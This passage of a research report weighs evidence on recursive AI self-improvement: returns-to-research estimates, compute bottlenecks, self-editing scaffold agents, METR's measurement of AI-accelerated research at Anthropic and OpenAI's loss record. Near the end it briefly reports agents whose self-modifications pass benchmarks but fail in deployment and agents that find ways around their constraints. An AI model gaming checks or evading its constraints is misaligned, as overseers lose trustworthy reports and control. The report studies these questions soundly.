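| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

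Only the range for language models is entirely above 1, and it depends on how one counts research. Ho and Whitfill counted published papers on language processing. This misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which language models use but which came largely from computer vision.

Ho and Whitfill also measured effort by OpenAI's staff and computing spend. From 2022 to 2025, computing spend grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff 2.3-fold, while language models' training efficiency tripled each year. If computing counts for two-thirds of research effort, which is their central guess, r is about 0.96. So two reasonable measures of effort in the same field put r on opposite sides of 1.

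Chan and colleagues add that estimates of r may be too high because companies' computing power grew rapidly over the same years. Some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may have required that extra computing power. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, including better scaffolds, which would make them too low. Self-improving agents improve their scaffolds, so their runs could fill this gap if anyone could estimate r from them.

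A single r may also be too coarse a measure. In the standard model, enough first-year students can replace any brilliant researcher, which Tadepalli finds implausible. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the research output per unit of computing on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Both need returns above 1, because people become the bottleneck if capability lags, and AI workers become too scarce if efficiency lags. The estimated return on capability is 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22), so efficiency is more likely to be the constraint.

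Tadepalli ran simulations that drew each uncertain input at random, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion. Better data on efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than better data on all the other inputs combined.

### The dispute over computing power

AI researchers need experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need computers. If AI multiplied the number of researchers while the number of computers stayed the same, each researcher could run fewer experiments.

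In Ho and Whitfill's simplest formula, research input is labour to the power of one-third times computing to the power of two-thirds, so doubling labour alone raises it by only 26%. Under this formula, holding computing fixed cuts r to a third of its value, which lowers even the estimate of 1.89 to 0.63 and puts all of their estimates below 1. If progress strictly requires both inputs to grow, fixed computing stops the acceleration whatever the value of r.

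Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, works through a formula in which labour is a poor substitute for computing. Under this formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress at most about 30 times. That rules out unlimited growth, but a year of progress at today's rate would still take only 12 days.

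The estimate depends largely on how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments, which the data don't settle. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found that labour and computing were strong substitutes in one model. In another, in which experiments must grow with the largest training runs, each was nearly useless without the other. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the second result some support, reporting that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing to find and check. But Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and might learn to do it better.

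The scaffold runs offer a small piece of evidence that thinking can replace most experiments when a scaffold's faults are simple. The experiments in these runs are benchmark tests, and ELITE nearly matched the DGM on SWE-bench Pro by having a model read the code instead. Thinking is much less likely to replace experiments for a new training method, since nobody can tell from its code how well it will work in a frontier model.

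### The time needed to go around the loop

When r is above 1, the continuous model predicts singular growth, in which A passes every finite level before some fixed date. Few people expect this to happen literally, but many forecasts use the model to approximate growth before some limit slows it.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that the prediction of a singularity relies on treating the feedback as instantaneous. A real loop takes time because each system must be designed, built and tested before it can help develop the next. Ord calls this delay the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can then be faster than exponential for a long time, but it can't reach a singularity.

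Singular growth requires generation times to shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. If generations take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, infinitely many fit into 4 years. If they take 1 year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, and there is no singularity. If the generations shorten fast enough, adding the same amount in each one is enough to produce a singularity.

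This changes how a forecaster should read an accelerating curve. Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after looks like the start of a singularity, but continuing the pattern leads only to very fast growth. (Ord also points out that fast growth may be dangerous enough. If AI made progress ten times faster without changing the curve's shape, each year would bring a decade of progress.)

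Scaffold loops are already short. The original DGM run averaged about four hours per iteration, and ELITE with DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged half an hour per generation. Chan and colleagues put the longest current training runs at three months or more, long enough for over 4,000 ELITE generations. But ELITE's gains had almost stopped after ten generations. Ord expects gains to fade like this when a loop changes only a small part of what makes AI better at research, and considers it very unlikely that a fixed model redesigning its own scaffold would take off.

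### Trying to read r from a run

The DGM's SWE-bench run shows how such an estimate goes wrong. If agents are numbered in order of creation, its best score was 40.5% at iteration 24 and 50.0% at iteration 80. Treating the score as the level of technology and each iteration as one unit of effort, we find that the score rose by 0.30 doublings while total effort rose by 1.74 doublings, so r would be 0.18.

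However, a score is not a level of technology, and the odds of success (tasks solved divided by tasks failed) are just as natural a measure. The odds rose from 0.68 to 1, which gives an r of 0.32 from the same two scores. Neither captures how much more research the agent can do, which A has to track if it is to feed back into E.

The count of effort also has no natural starting point. Total effort should include the work people did to build the starting agent. If that work was equivalent to 100 iterations, total effort rose from 124 to 180 units, and r is 0.57. If it was equivalent to 500, r is 2.1. Whether r is above or below 1 therefore depends on a number nobody knows.

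Research effort is also hard to separate from the agent's ability in these runs. Suppose an agent's technology grows by the same percentage in every iteration. Its research ability and the difficulty of finding improvements may both stay constant, or both may double each time the technology doubles. The growth curve is the same in either case, but progress would slow down only in the second if the original agent took over the editing. Studies of industry can use some variation in effort, because companies decide how many people to hire. In these runs, the number of edits follows a fixed schedule, and their quality changes along with the agent. The DGM's fixed-improver run helps separate these two explanations, but it covers only one alternative editor.

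Another problem is that agents fix the easiest faults first, so early gains are a poor guide to the returns on the next hundred edits. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give an example from AI hardware in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If the code for a calculation uses only half of a chip's capacity, AI may improve the code very quickly but can never make it more than twice as fast.

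Finally, the base model doesn't change. Cunningham and colleagues describe a process with two necessary parts whose computing costs add up, so that

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the parts. Let A₁ stand for the base model and stay at 1, while the scaffold's A₂ doubles from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. Overall efficiency rises from 0.50 to 0.67, 0.80 and 0.89. The same improvement in the scaffold brings gains of 33%, then 20%, then 11%, and no scaffold can take the total past 1. An agent's skill doesn't literally obey this formula, but the same thing would happen wherever the model and scaffold depend on each other. A low r measured late in a run could therefore reflect the frozen model, not a shortage of ideas for the scaffold.

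### A curve that accelerates without compounding

A steepening curve wouldn't solve these problems. Liu and colleagues tested the reasoning behind MGM in a simulation, which happens to show why. They represent an agent as a list of L components, such as ways of finding the right file or checking a change, and each component is either right or wrong. Every task depends on k of them, and the agent solves the task only if all k are right. If d components are wrong, the chance of solving a task is

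((L − d) / L)^k

Suppose that k is 5 and that the agent repairs a tenth of its components in each round, starting with 60% right.

| Components right (%) | Tasks solved (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7.8 | – |
| 70 | 16.8 | 9 |
| 80 | 32.8 | 16 |
| 90 | 59.0 | 26 |
| 100 | 100 | 41 |

The gains grow with each repair, although the agent makes repairs at a constant rate and never gets better at making them. Early repairs seem to do little because most tasks still fail on some other component. Later repairs fix the last faulty component for many tasks at once.

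Assuming a steady rate of repair is generous, because faults become rarer as the agent fixes them. In Liu and colleagues' model, an ordinary edit changes one of the k components behind a failed task. The edit picks a faulty component 43% of the time when 60% of all components are right, but only 24% of the time when 90% are right. Each repair is worth about five times as many points at 90% as at 60%, however, so the expected gain per edit still almost triples with no change in the editor's skill, ignoring edits that break something.

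Real scaffolds are messier, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Some components matter more than others, and tasks need different numbers of them. The example also widens the range of estimates that different units produce. If the share of correct components were the true level of technology and k were 5, the DGM's two scores would give an r of 0.04, compared with 0.18 from the raw scores and 0.32 from the odds.

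A forecaster would be wrong to treat an upward bend in these curves as proof of compounding. No published curve steepens towards its end, so nobody has yet made this mistake with real data.

### Allowing for the ceiling

The opposite mistake is to treat every flattening curve as a loss of momentum, when scores have to flatten as they approach 100%. One common correction is to convert each score p into log-odds:

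ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and log-odds have no upper limit. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75 because it halves the remaining failures. The table applies this measure to the two ELITE runs for which Ren and colleagues report intermediate scores.

| Base model | Accepted updates | Score (%) | Log-odds | Log-odds gained per update |
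|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 60.0 | 0.41 | – |
| | 1 | 81.7 | 1.50 | 1.09 |
| | 5 | 86.7 | 1.87 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 71.7 | 0.93 | – |
| | 1 | 73.3 | 1.01 | 0.08 |
| | 3 | 80.0 | 1.39 | 0.19 |
| | 6 | 83.3 | 1.61 | 0.07 |

The DeepSeek run slows sharply even after the correction. Its first update gained 1.09, and the next four gained an average of 0.09. The difference is about two standard errors if the scores are independent. The slowdown would still appear if faulty tests put the true ceiling lower. With a ceiling of 90%, the first update would have gained 1.59 and the next four an average of 0.24.

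The run with Claude Opus 5.5 doesn't slow as clearly. Its gain per update rises and then falls back to about where it began. But each log-odds value has a standard error of about 0.3, so steady progress, a slowdown and a modest acceleration would all fit the data. The last three updates together gained two tasks out of 60.

Log-odds correct for the ceiling, but they aren't a true scale of ability either. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks steady in Elo ratings but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, because Elo is a logarithm of those odds. For the simulated agent with k at 5, switching to log-odds removes most of the false acceleration in the middle but makes it far worse at the end. The first three rounds gain 0.87, 0.88 and 1.08 in log-odds, and the last gains an infinite amount.

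### Comparing saved improvers

Measuring how much an agent improves other agents would give a better estimate than inferring this from its own score. Researchers could save the improver at several points in a run, say at iterations 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80, and give each saved version a copy of the same starting agent, the same budget and the same new tasks. They would then compare how much each version improved its copy. This would extend the same-start comparison in Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' hyperagents experiment, which did not follow one improver through its generations.

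The details matter:

- The budget should be in dollars or computing, not iterations.
- The final scores should come from tasks that played no part in either the original run or the new searches.
- Some starting agents should be weak and others strong, to show how much harder improvements become.
- Each improver should also get a doubled budget in some searches, to show how much extra effort helps.
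- The researchers should repeat the whole procedure with several original runs, because all the improvers saved from one run share its luck.

Varying the budget and the starting agent independently would help separate the effects of effort, ability and difficulty. Ho and Whitfill want a similar experiment for human research, in which experimenters would randomly give researchers different computing budgets and see how much they discover.

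Five improvers, three starting agents, two budgets and five repeats make 150 searches. A DGM run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost $45, so at that price, and $90 for the doubled budget, the searches would cost about $10,000. Testing the final agents on 200 new tasks each would add about $1,700. For each run whose improvers were tested, the experiment would therefore cost roughly half as much as the original DGM run. If repeated searches varied as little as the DGM's three Polyglot runs did, five repeats would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about 5 points between two improvers. Many more repeats would be needed if the searches varied more.

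Suppose the five improvers, in order, added 10, 14, 14, 14 and 14 points to the same agent. That would mean one early repair made the improver better, and compounding ended there. Gains of 10, 12, 14, 17 and 21 points would mean that each improver was better than the last, though the ordinary score curve might not show it.

The results would also test the simple growth model's assumption that research effort rises in proportion to technology. More generally, E might rise as A^φ, and then growth accelerates only if r × φ is above 1. If each doubling of an improver's own technology level lets it do for $1.00 what its predecessor did for $1.20, then φ is 0.26, and r would have to be above 3.8 for growth to accelerate, which is near the top of the published ranges.

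Cunningham and colleagues apply the same logic to AI companies. They roughly estimate that for the acceleration to sustain itself, each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, would have to raise research productivity by 15%. Since coding agents arrived, the figure has been about 9%, though it seems to be rising.

Even a perfect version of the experiment would measure only the returns to research on scaffolds for one frozen model, not on training methods, where experiments cost far more and take far longer. It might also overstate how long the model can keep finding good scaffold ideas, since a model can recall known techniques from its training more easily than it can invent new ones. If the known techniques ran out, improvements could suddenly become much harder to find, with no sign of this in the earlier gains.

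The tasks would still be ones a computer can check quickly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without the broad ones doing so, and an improver's growing skill with coding agents might therefore not extend to work that has no clear score.

The experiment would also cover only the range of ability that the saved improvers spanned. Ord shows that without strong assumptions about the shape of the growth curve, no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out an explosion, because returns can be weak in one stretch and strong in a later one, or the reverse. An r × φ above 1 between iterations 0 and 80 would be evidence for acceleration, but Ord would also want to know whether the figure was rising or falling and how much shorter the loop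 could get.

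## Evidence from laboratories where AI helps to build the next model

Every run described so far kept the base model frozen. AI companies also use AI to help train new base models, each of which then helps to build the next. Almost everything changes between generations, including the weights, the training data, the methods and the amount of computing power, which the companies keep increasing. People choose the research questions and judge the results. Each generation takes months, whereas an iteration of the original DGM took about four hours, so outsiders have seen only a few generations.

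### AlphaEvolve and the cost of training Gemini

AlphaEvolve is a program-search system that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models and announced in 2025. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, and a language model takes some of the better ones and writes changed versions. An evaluator, usually code that the user supplies, runs and scores each version. The loop is much like the DGM's, except that AlphaEvolve improves programs for an outside task and never edits itself. It can contribute to its own improvement only if the task is part of training or running Gemini.

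One of several tasks DeepMind gave AlphaEvolve was to speed up the matrix multiplication that makes up most of Gemini's training. A kernel, the small program that does each multiplication on a chip, has to cut large matrices into tiles that fit the chip's fast memory. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing it. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues report in the white paper *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that the new rule made the kernels 23% faster on average than the engineers' rule had, and that Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. The search took days, while engineers had previously needed months for such work.

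The gain shrank from 23% to 1% because these kernels account for little of the total. If a program takes up a share f of the training time and becomes s times as fast, the share of the total time saved is

f × (1 − 1/s)

With s at 1.23 and a saving of 1%, f is about 5%. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only that 5%.

The saving is also small next to the usual pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill use an estimate that language models' training efficiency has tripled each year. At that rate, a 1% saving equals about three days of progress. Savings on different parts add up, and the survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and compiler output among AlphaEvolve's other uses. According to Novikov and colleagues, the scheduling work recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources. They call the gains from this feedback moderate and say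 that each cycle takes months.

For the loop to compound, a better Gemini must also make AlphaEvolve better. Georgiev and colleagues tested this by running AlphaEvolve with an expensive model and a much cheaper one. On a fairly easy mathematical problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but was still cheaper overall. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate solutions. Better models therefore help, mainly on hard problems. But the two models differed greatly in price and ability, and a model that costs 1% less to train need not be any better.

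People also still do some of the work. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed a few hours at most to set up a mathematical problem, while the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. The setup time probably depends on how easily someone can write down a good score. A kernel is ideal for this because faster is better and a test takes little time. A new training method is much harder to score because its value may only become clear in a large and expensive model.

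### From more code to faster research

Coding agents can help with far more of the work than a kernel search can. Alphabet says AI now generates half of the new code at Google. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, estimated what the eightfold rise means for research. Suppose researchers used to spend a share β of their time on code, and AI multiplies their code output by M but helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, their total output rises by a factor of

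M^β

With β at one half and M at 8, the factor is 2.8. It barely changes if code substitutes for other work somewhat better or worse than the model assumes. For example, if extra code were of little use without extra thinking, researchers would have moved much of their time from coding to thinking. Their code output could then have risen eightfold only if AI had made the coding itself more than 20 times faster. The time saved would still bring the factor to about 2.75.

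The estimate is much more sensitive to the value of a line of code. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers' changes were 1.2 to 2.6 times as long when they were allowed to use AI. If Anthropic's new code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase is 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate drops to about 2. Some of the code may also be barely useful, such as code for a diagram of a project's tasks that nobody would have bothered to program by hand. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

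Research speeds up less than the researchers do, because they also need computers to test their ideas. In a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Kwa adopts, the pace of research is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

If labour rises by a factor of 2.83 and computing stays the same, research goes 1.77 times as fast. An eightfold increase in code therefore less than doubles research speed, and even that gain assumes the extra code is as valuable as the old.

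### METR's measurements at Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure how quickly the models improve, as METR did in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises it. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

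The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared its growth since October 2025 with the earlier rate.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) |
| AECI, other reasonable choices of analysis | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times | – |
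| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times | 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

At twice the speed, the models made about two years of ordinary progress in one. The lower figure of 1.4 may mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR doesn't settle which explanation is right.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that newer, unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in the documentation for a smaller Claude model. This strengthened the case that progress is accelerating. With public models alone, Mowshowitz writes, one could still argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate.

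These figures all concern tasks with clear answers, and METR is uncertain how far they apply to other work. Models are also approaching the maximum scores on the benchmarks, so the index depends more and more on the few tasks that still separate the best models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

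Readers can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed it. According to METR, Anthropic did so because the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Seeing it might not settle the matter, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to put it together.

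Anthropic's earlier statements show that what a company leaves out can matter a lot. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

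Anthropic's safety policy sets that threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. The policy counts expected as well as observed progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it might soon meet the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. Neither statement is independent evidence for METR's result, because Anthropic's is a forecast and Cotra's relies on METR's findings.

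### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. On the simplest reading, if progress now runs at twice its old speed, it would run at 1.2 times the old speed without AI's help. METR calls this guess substantially uncertain, and most of its reasons are redacted. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, so any large effect must have come from AI working with people. Researchers described early signs that this might soon change.

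More staff is an unlikely explanation. Cotra argues that the human workforce is still growing at about the same rate as before. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

But training compute doesn't include the computing power used for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below 50% once this is counted. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments, and some of the speedup then comes from that extra computing power. Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. If labour and experimental computing power grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the growth in research speed, which reduces METR's 80% to 44%.

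An incentive to buy computers does not show that anyone bought them, and METR saw data that Tadepalli did not. Still, the division of compute is one of the less well-tested parts of the assessment. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. Moving compute towards capabilities could speed up progress without any help from AI.

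New methods could also explain the speedup. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running page begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's models had a similar speedup in 2024, a year before Anthropic's. Their rate of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning (RL) to learn to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they weren't good enough. Anthropic's speedup was about the same size, and progress before and after it was roughly steady, so it could have come from the same change in method, made later.

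Epoch AI offers some evidence that one method can do this. It found that the earlier acceleration came within a few months of increases in RL and in the computation models spend on each answer. Its index from one coding benchmark, where models get five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Recent RL has not focused on that setting, which may explain why.

METR partly agrees, since it thinks other factors probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025, but it claims that AI is now the main reason progress remains fast. These accounts are hard to tell apart using the public record, because under either one the rate of progress would have doubled and then stayed there for a year.

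### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In late November 2026, OpenAI published a record that avoids the problem of full benchmarks. A base model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of

−ln(probability of the token that actually came next)

A model's loss is lower when it predicts better. OpenAI reported the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same set of its own code, which it had kept out of training. According to the excerpts in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published the record to propose loss as a shared measure for safety standards. The record was not an experiment on whether AI had sped up research.

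In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, therefore fell by about 2% a year before the break and about 14% a year after it. The break is more striking because, under the usual scaling laws, each further drop of the same size requires multiplying compute by a larger factor.

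A sudden drop in loss can come from work that people finished long before. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) proposes this as the default explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, according to gw, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the company fixed its pretraining, added two years of ordinary human research and then used computing power it had been unable to use before. All three gains would lower the loss within a few months.

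If this account is right, the loss should fall more slowly again once OpenAI has caught up. If AI help is the cause, the loss should keep falling at the fast rate or speed up. The record includes only about nine months of fast decline, which is too little to tell which explanation is correct.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on the RL stage, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. (Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and published the company's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI.) Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the difference coming from RL. A large improvement in loss may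 also bring a smaller improvement in what the finished model can do.

The two kinds of measure disagree. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note of 5 December on why OpenAI's loss breaks from its trend while two capability indices do not. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output, so a better base model doesn't always gain as much from thinking for longer. The acceleration appeared in the capability index at Anthropic and in the loss at OpenAI, so treating the two as measurements of the same effect would be a mistake.

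### Whether the next speedup would be larger

If METR is right about Anthropic, AI must be helping its researchers a great deal. Cotra shows why with a chain of estimates. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the software uses that power. If each contributed half of past progress and computing power keeps growing at the same rate, software progress has to triple for total progress to double. And if software progress rises only with the square root of labour, because experiments matter as much as labour does, researchers have to work as if they were nine times as fast.

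With other reasonable assumptions, Cotra gets a required speedup of four to nine times. This requirement then grows during the year because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra guesses that it is now about ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times, but self-reports are poor evidence. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had slowed them down by about as much.

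One speedup is a poor guide to the next. By the same arithmetic, for total progress to go four times as fast as it originally did, software progress would have to go seven times as fast, which would take 49 times as much labour. So the first doubling needs a ninefold increase in labour and the second needs more than another fivefold, even if ideas don't get harder to find. The second factor is smaller only because software makes up more of the total by then. It is unclear whether better models will provide that much extra help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

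AI help can therefore grow while progress stays at its new speed, just as rising difficulty can hide compounding in an archive run. To find out whether the feedback is getting stronger, researchers would need to measure the rate of progress over several generations of models. Comparing the rate before and after October 2025 shows only one change.

### Why laboratory evidence is closer to the question and harder to check

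Laboratory evidence bears more directly on recursive self-improvement because the loop includes training the next model, whereas an archive run improves only the scaffold around one model. A better training method can raise the limit set by the model's weights, which may benefit every scaffold that later uses the new model. Laboratory work also includes tasks that recursive self-improvement requires, such as choosing experiments, interpreting noisy results and deciding what is worth a large training run. For a forecaster, a doubling at Anthropic that is only partly due to AI matters more than the DGM's 30-point gain, even though the latter is far better documented.

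But archive runs are much easier to learn from. The code for SICA, the DGM and HGM is public, so other researchers can repeat the runs, and Ren and colleagues did so for as little as $30. The records can include every agent's parent, code and score, with nothing redacted for commercial reasons. The base model, computing budget and tasks stay the same unless someone changes them.

Most importantly, researchers can rerun the loop without the improvement. Zhang and colleagues kept the starting agent as the editor throughout and found that about three-fifths of the gain remained. To run the equivalent test, a company would have to do a year of research without its new models, which no company would agree to.

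Even small experiments of that kind have become difficult. In February, METR (2026) reported that many more software developers were declining to take part in its trials because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who refuse probably benefit most from AI, so the measured speedup is likely to be too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. It considers the results very weak evidence of how much the speedup had grown since early 2025.

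A company could still use the same-start comparison from the archive experiments. It could give several generations of its models the same outdated training code, the same computing budget and no human help, then measure how much each one improved the model that the code produces. This would leave out whatever people and AI achieve only by working together, which seems to be most of what they achieve at present. But it would separate the effect of better models from the effects of more computers and staff. With three or more generations, it would also show whether the improvement from one to the next was growing.

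## What researchers and forecasters conclude from this evidence

Developers, reviewers of the field and forecasters have drawn very different conclusions about self-improving AI. Their judgements count as evidence, since some of them know more about these systems than has been published. But how much weight a judgement deserves depends on the evidence behind it, and judgements based on the same report are not independent of each other.

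### The strong reading

In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues say the DGM moves AI closer to an "open-ended, self-accelerating trajectory, much like science itself". Their argument relies mostly on this comparison. In science, new instruments lead to discoveries, some of which are better instruments, and they hope an agent's tools will work the same way. Later agents in the DGM's run did build on agent 24's editing tool, which supports part of the argument. But the gain per iteration fell to about a fifth after that agent, so the run doesn't support the claim of acceleration.

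The argument in *Hyperagents* is more careful. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note that a fixed improver limits what a system can become. Adding another program to improve the improver wouldn't solve this, because that program would be fixed too. They therefore let the improver edit itself, which they say could "in principle" make progress self-accelerating.

The hyperagent researchers also conclude that gains compound across runs. In the main experiment behind this claim, there was no statistically significant difference between transferred and fresh hyperagents after 200 iterations. In another test, the researchers paired a human-designed mathematics grader with a transferred meta agent. After 200 iterations, accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, while the average error barely changed. Improving a good hand-built design is useful, but this result doesn't show whether improvement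 was speeding up.

The company Sakana AI makes the most ambitious claims. In June 2026, Sakana's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* announced a Recursive Self-Improvement Lab, which builds partly on the DGM. The company describes a "trajectory of exponentially improving AI", in which models designed for agents power an automated scientist, which in turn builds better models.

The announcement lists other impressive projects. One of Sakana AI's agents won a programming contest with 804 human participants. Another system needed only 150 trial programs to solve difficult optimisation problems, and also found a new formula for training one type of language model. But Sakana AI gives no example of one of these systems building the model that powers the next, which exponential growth would require. The announcement is also a recruitment notice, so it is likely to be optimistic.

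### Limits that the developers and surveys report

The developers are cautious about their results. Zhang and colleagues call it an open question whether a longer DGM run would keep producing gains, and they describe benchmark gains as necessary but insufficient evidence of general progress in AI. In the November 2026 version of *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement", which they call the long-term motivation for the work. Anyone who cites either paper as evidence of acceleration is therefore claiming more than its authors do.

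Sakana AI also reports seeing self-modifications that pass benchmarks but fail in deployment, and agents that find ways around their constraints. It calls such failures the central engineering problem of recursive self-improvement.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, covering systems that range from those that revise their own answers to those that conduct AI research. They conclude that labels such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" mix up fundamentally different ambitions. They classify systems by what each one improves and how much of the loop runs without people. Under that scheme, the DGM improves its own behaviour, but not its evaluator or the research process around it.

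A second survey with the same main title, by Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), compares the evidence for different methods by whether researchers tested them independently, controlled their resources, checked for transfer and followed them for several rounds. The survey finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that existing studies do not establish "reliably accelerating self-improvement".

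That is a fair summary of the fixed-improver and same-start experiments. They did not establish acceleration, but they don't rule it out. With one to five runs per method, most of them could easily have missed a weak effect.

### What the sceptics add

In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, an article for the German magazine Der Spiegel, Schlak (2026) interviewed Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI at Stanford. Yang argues that self-improvement still depends on people because they decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and because AI is not yet good enough at judging its own work. Without that judgement, Yang says, the self-improvement loop may stop after its first round.

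The first reason is weaker than it sounds. A hyperagent can edit any part of its own program, and the base model in ELITE proposed all the changes. But people still set the overall goal, and in most systems they also chose the tests.

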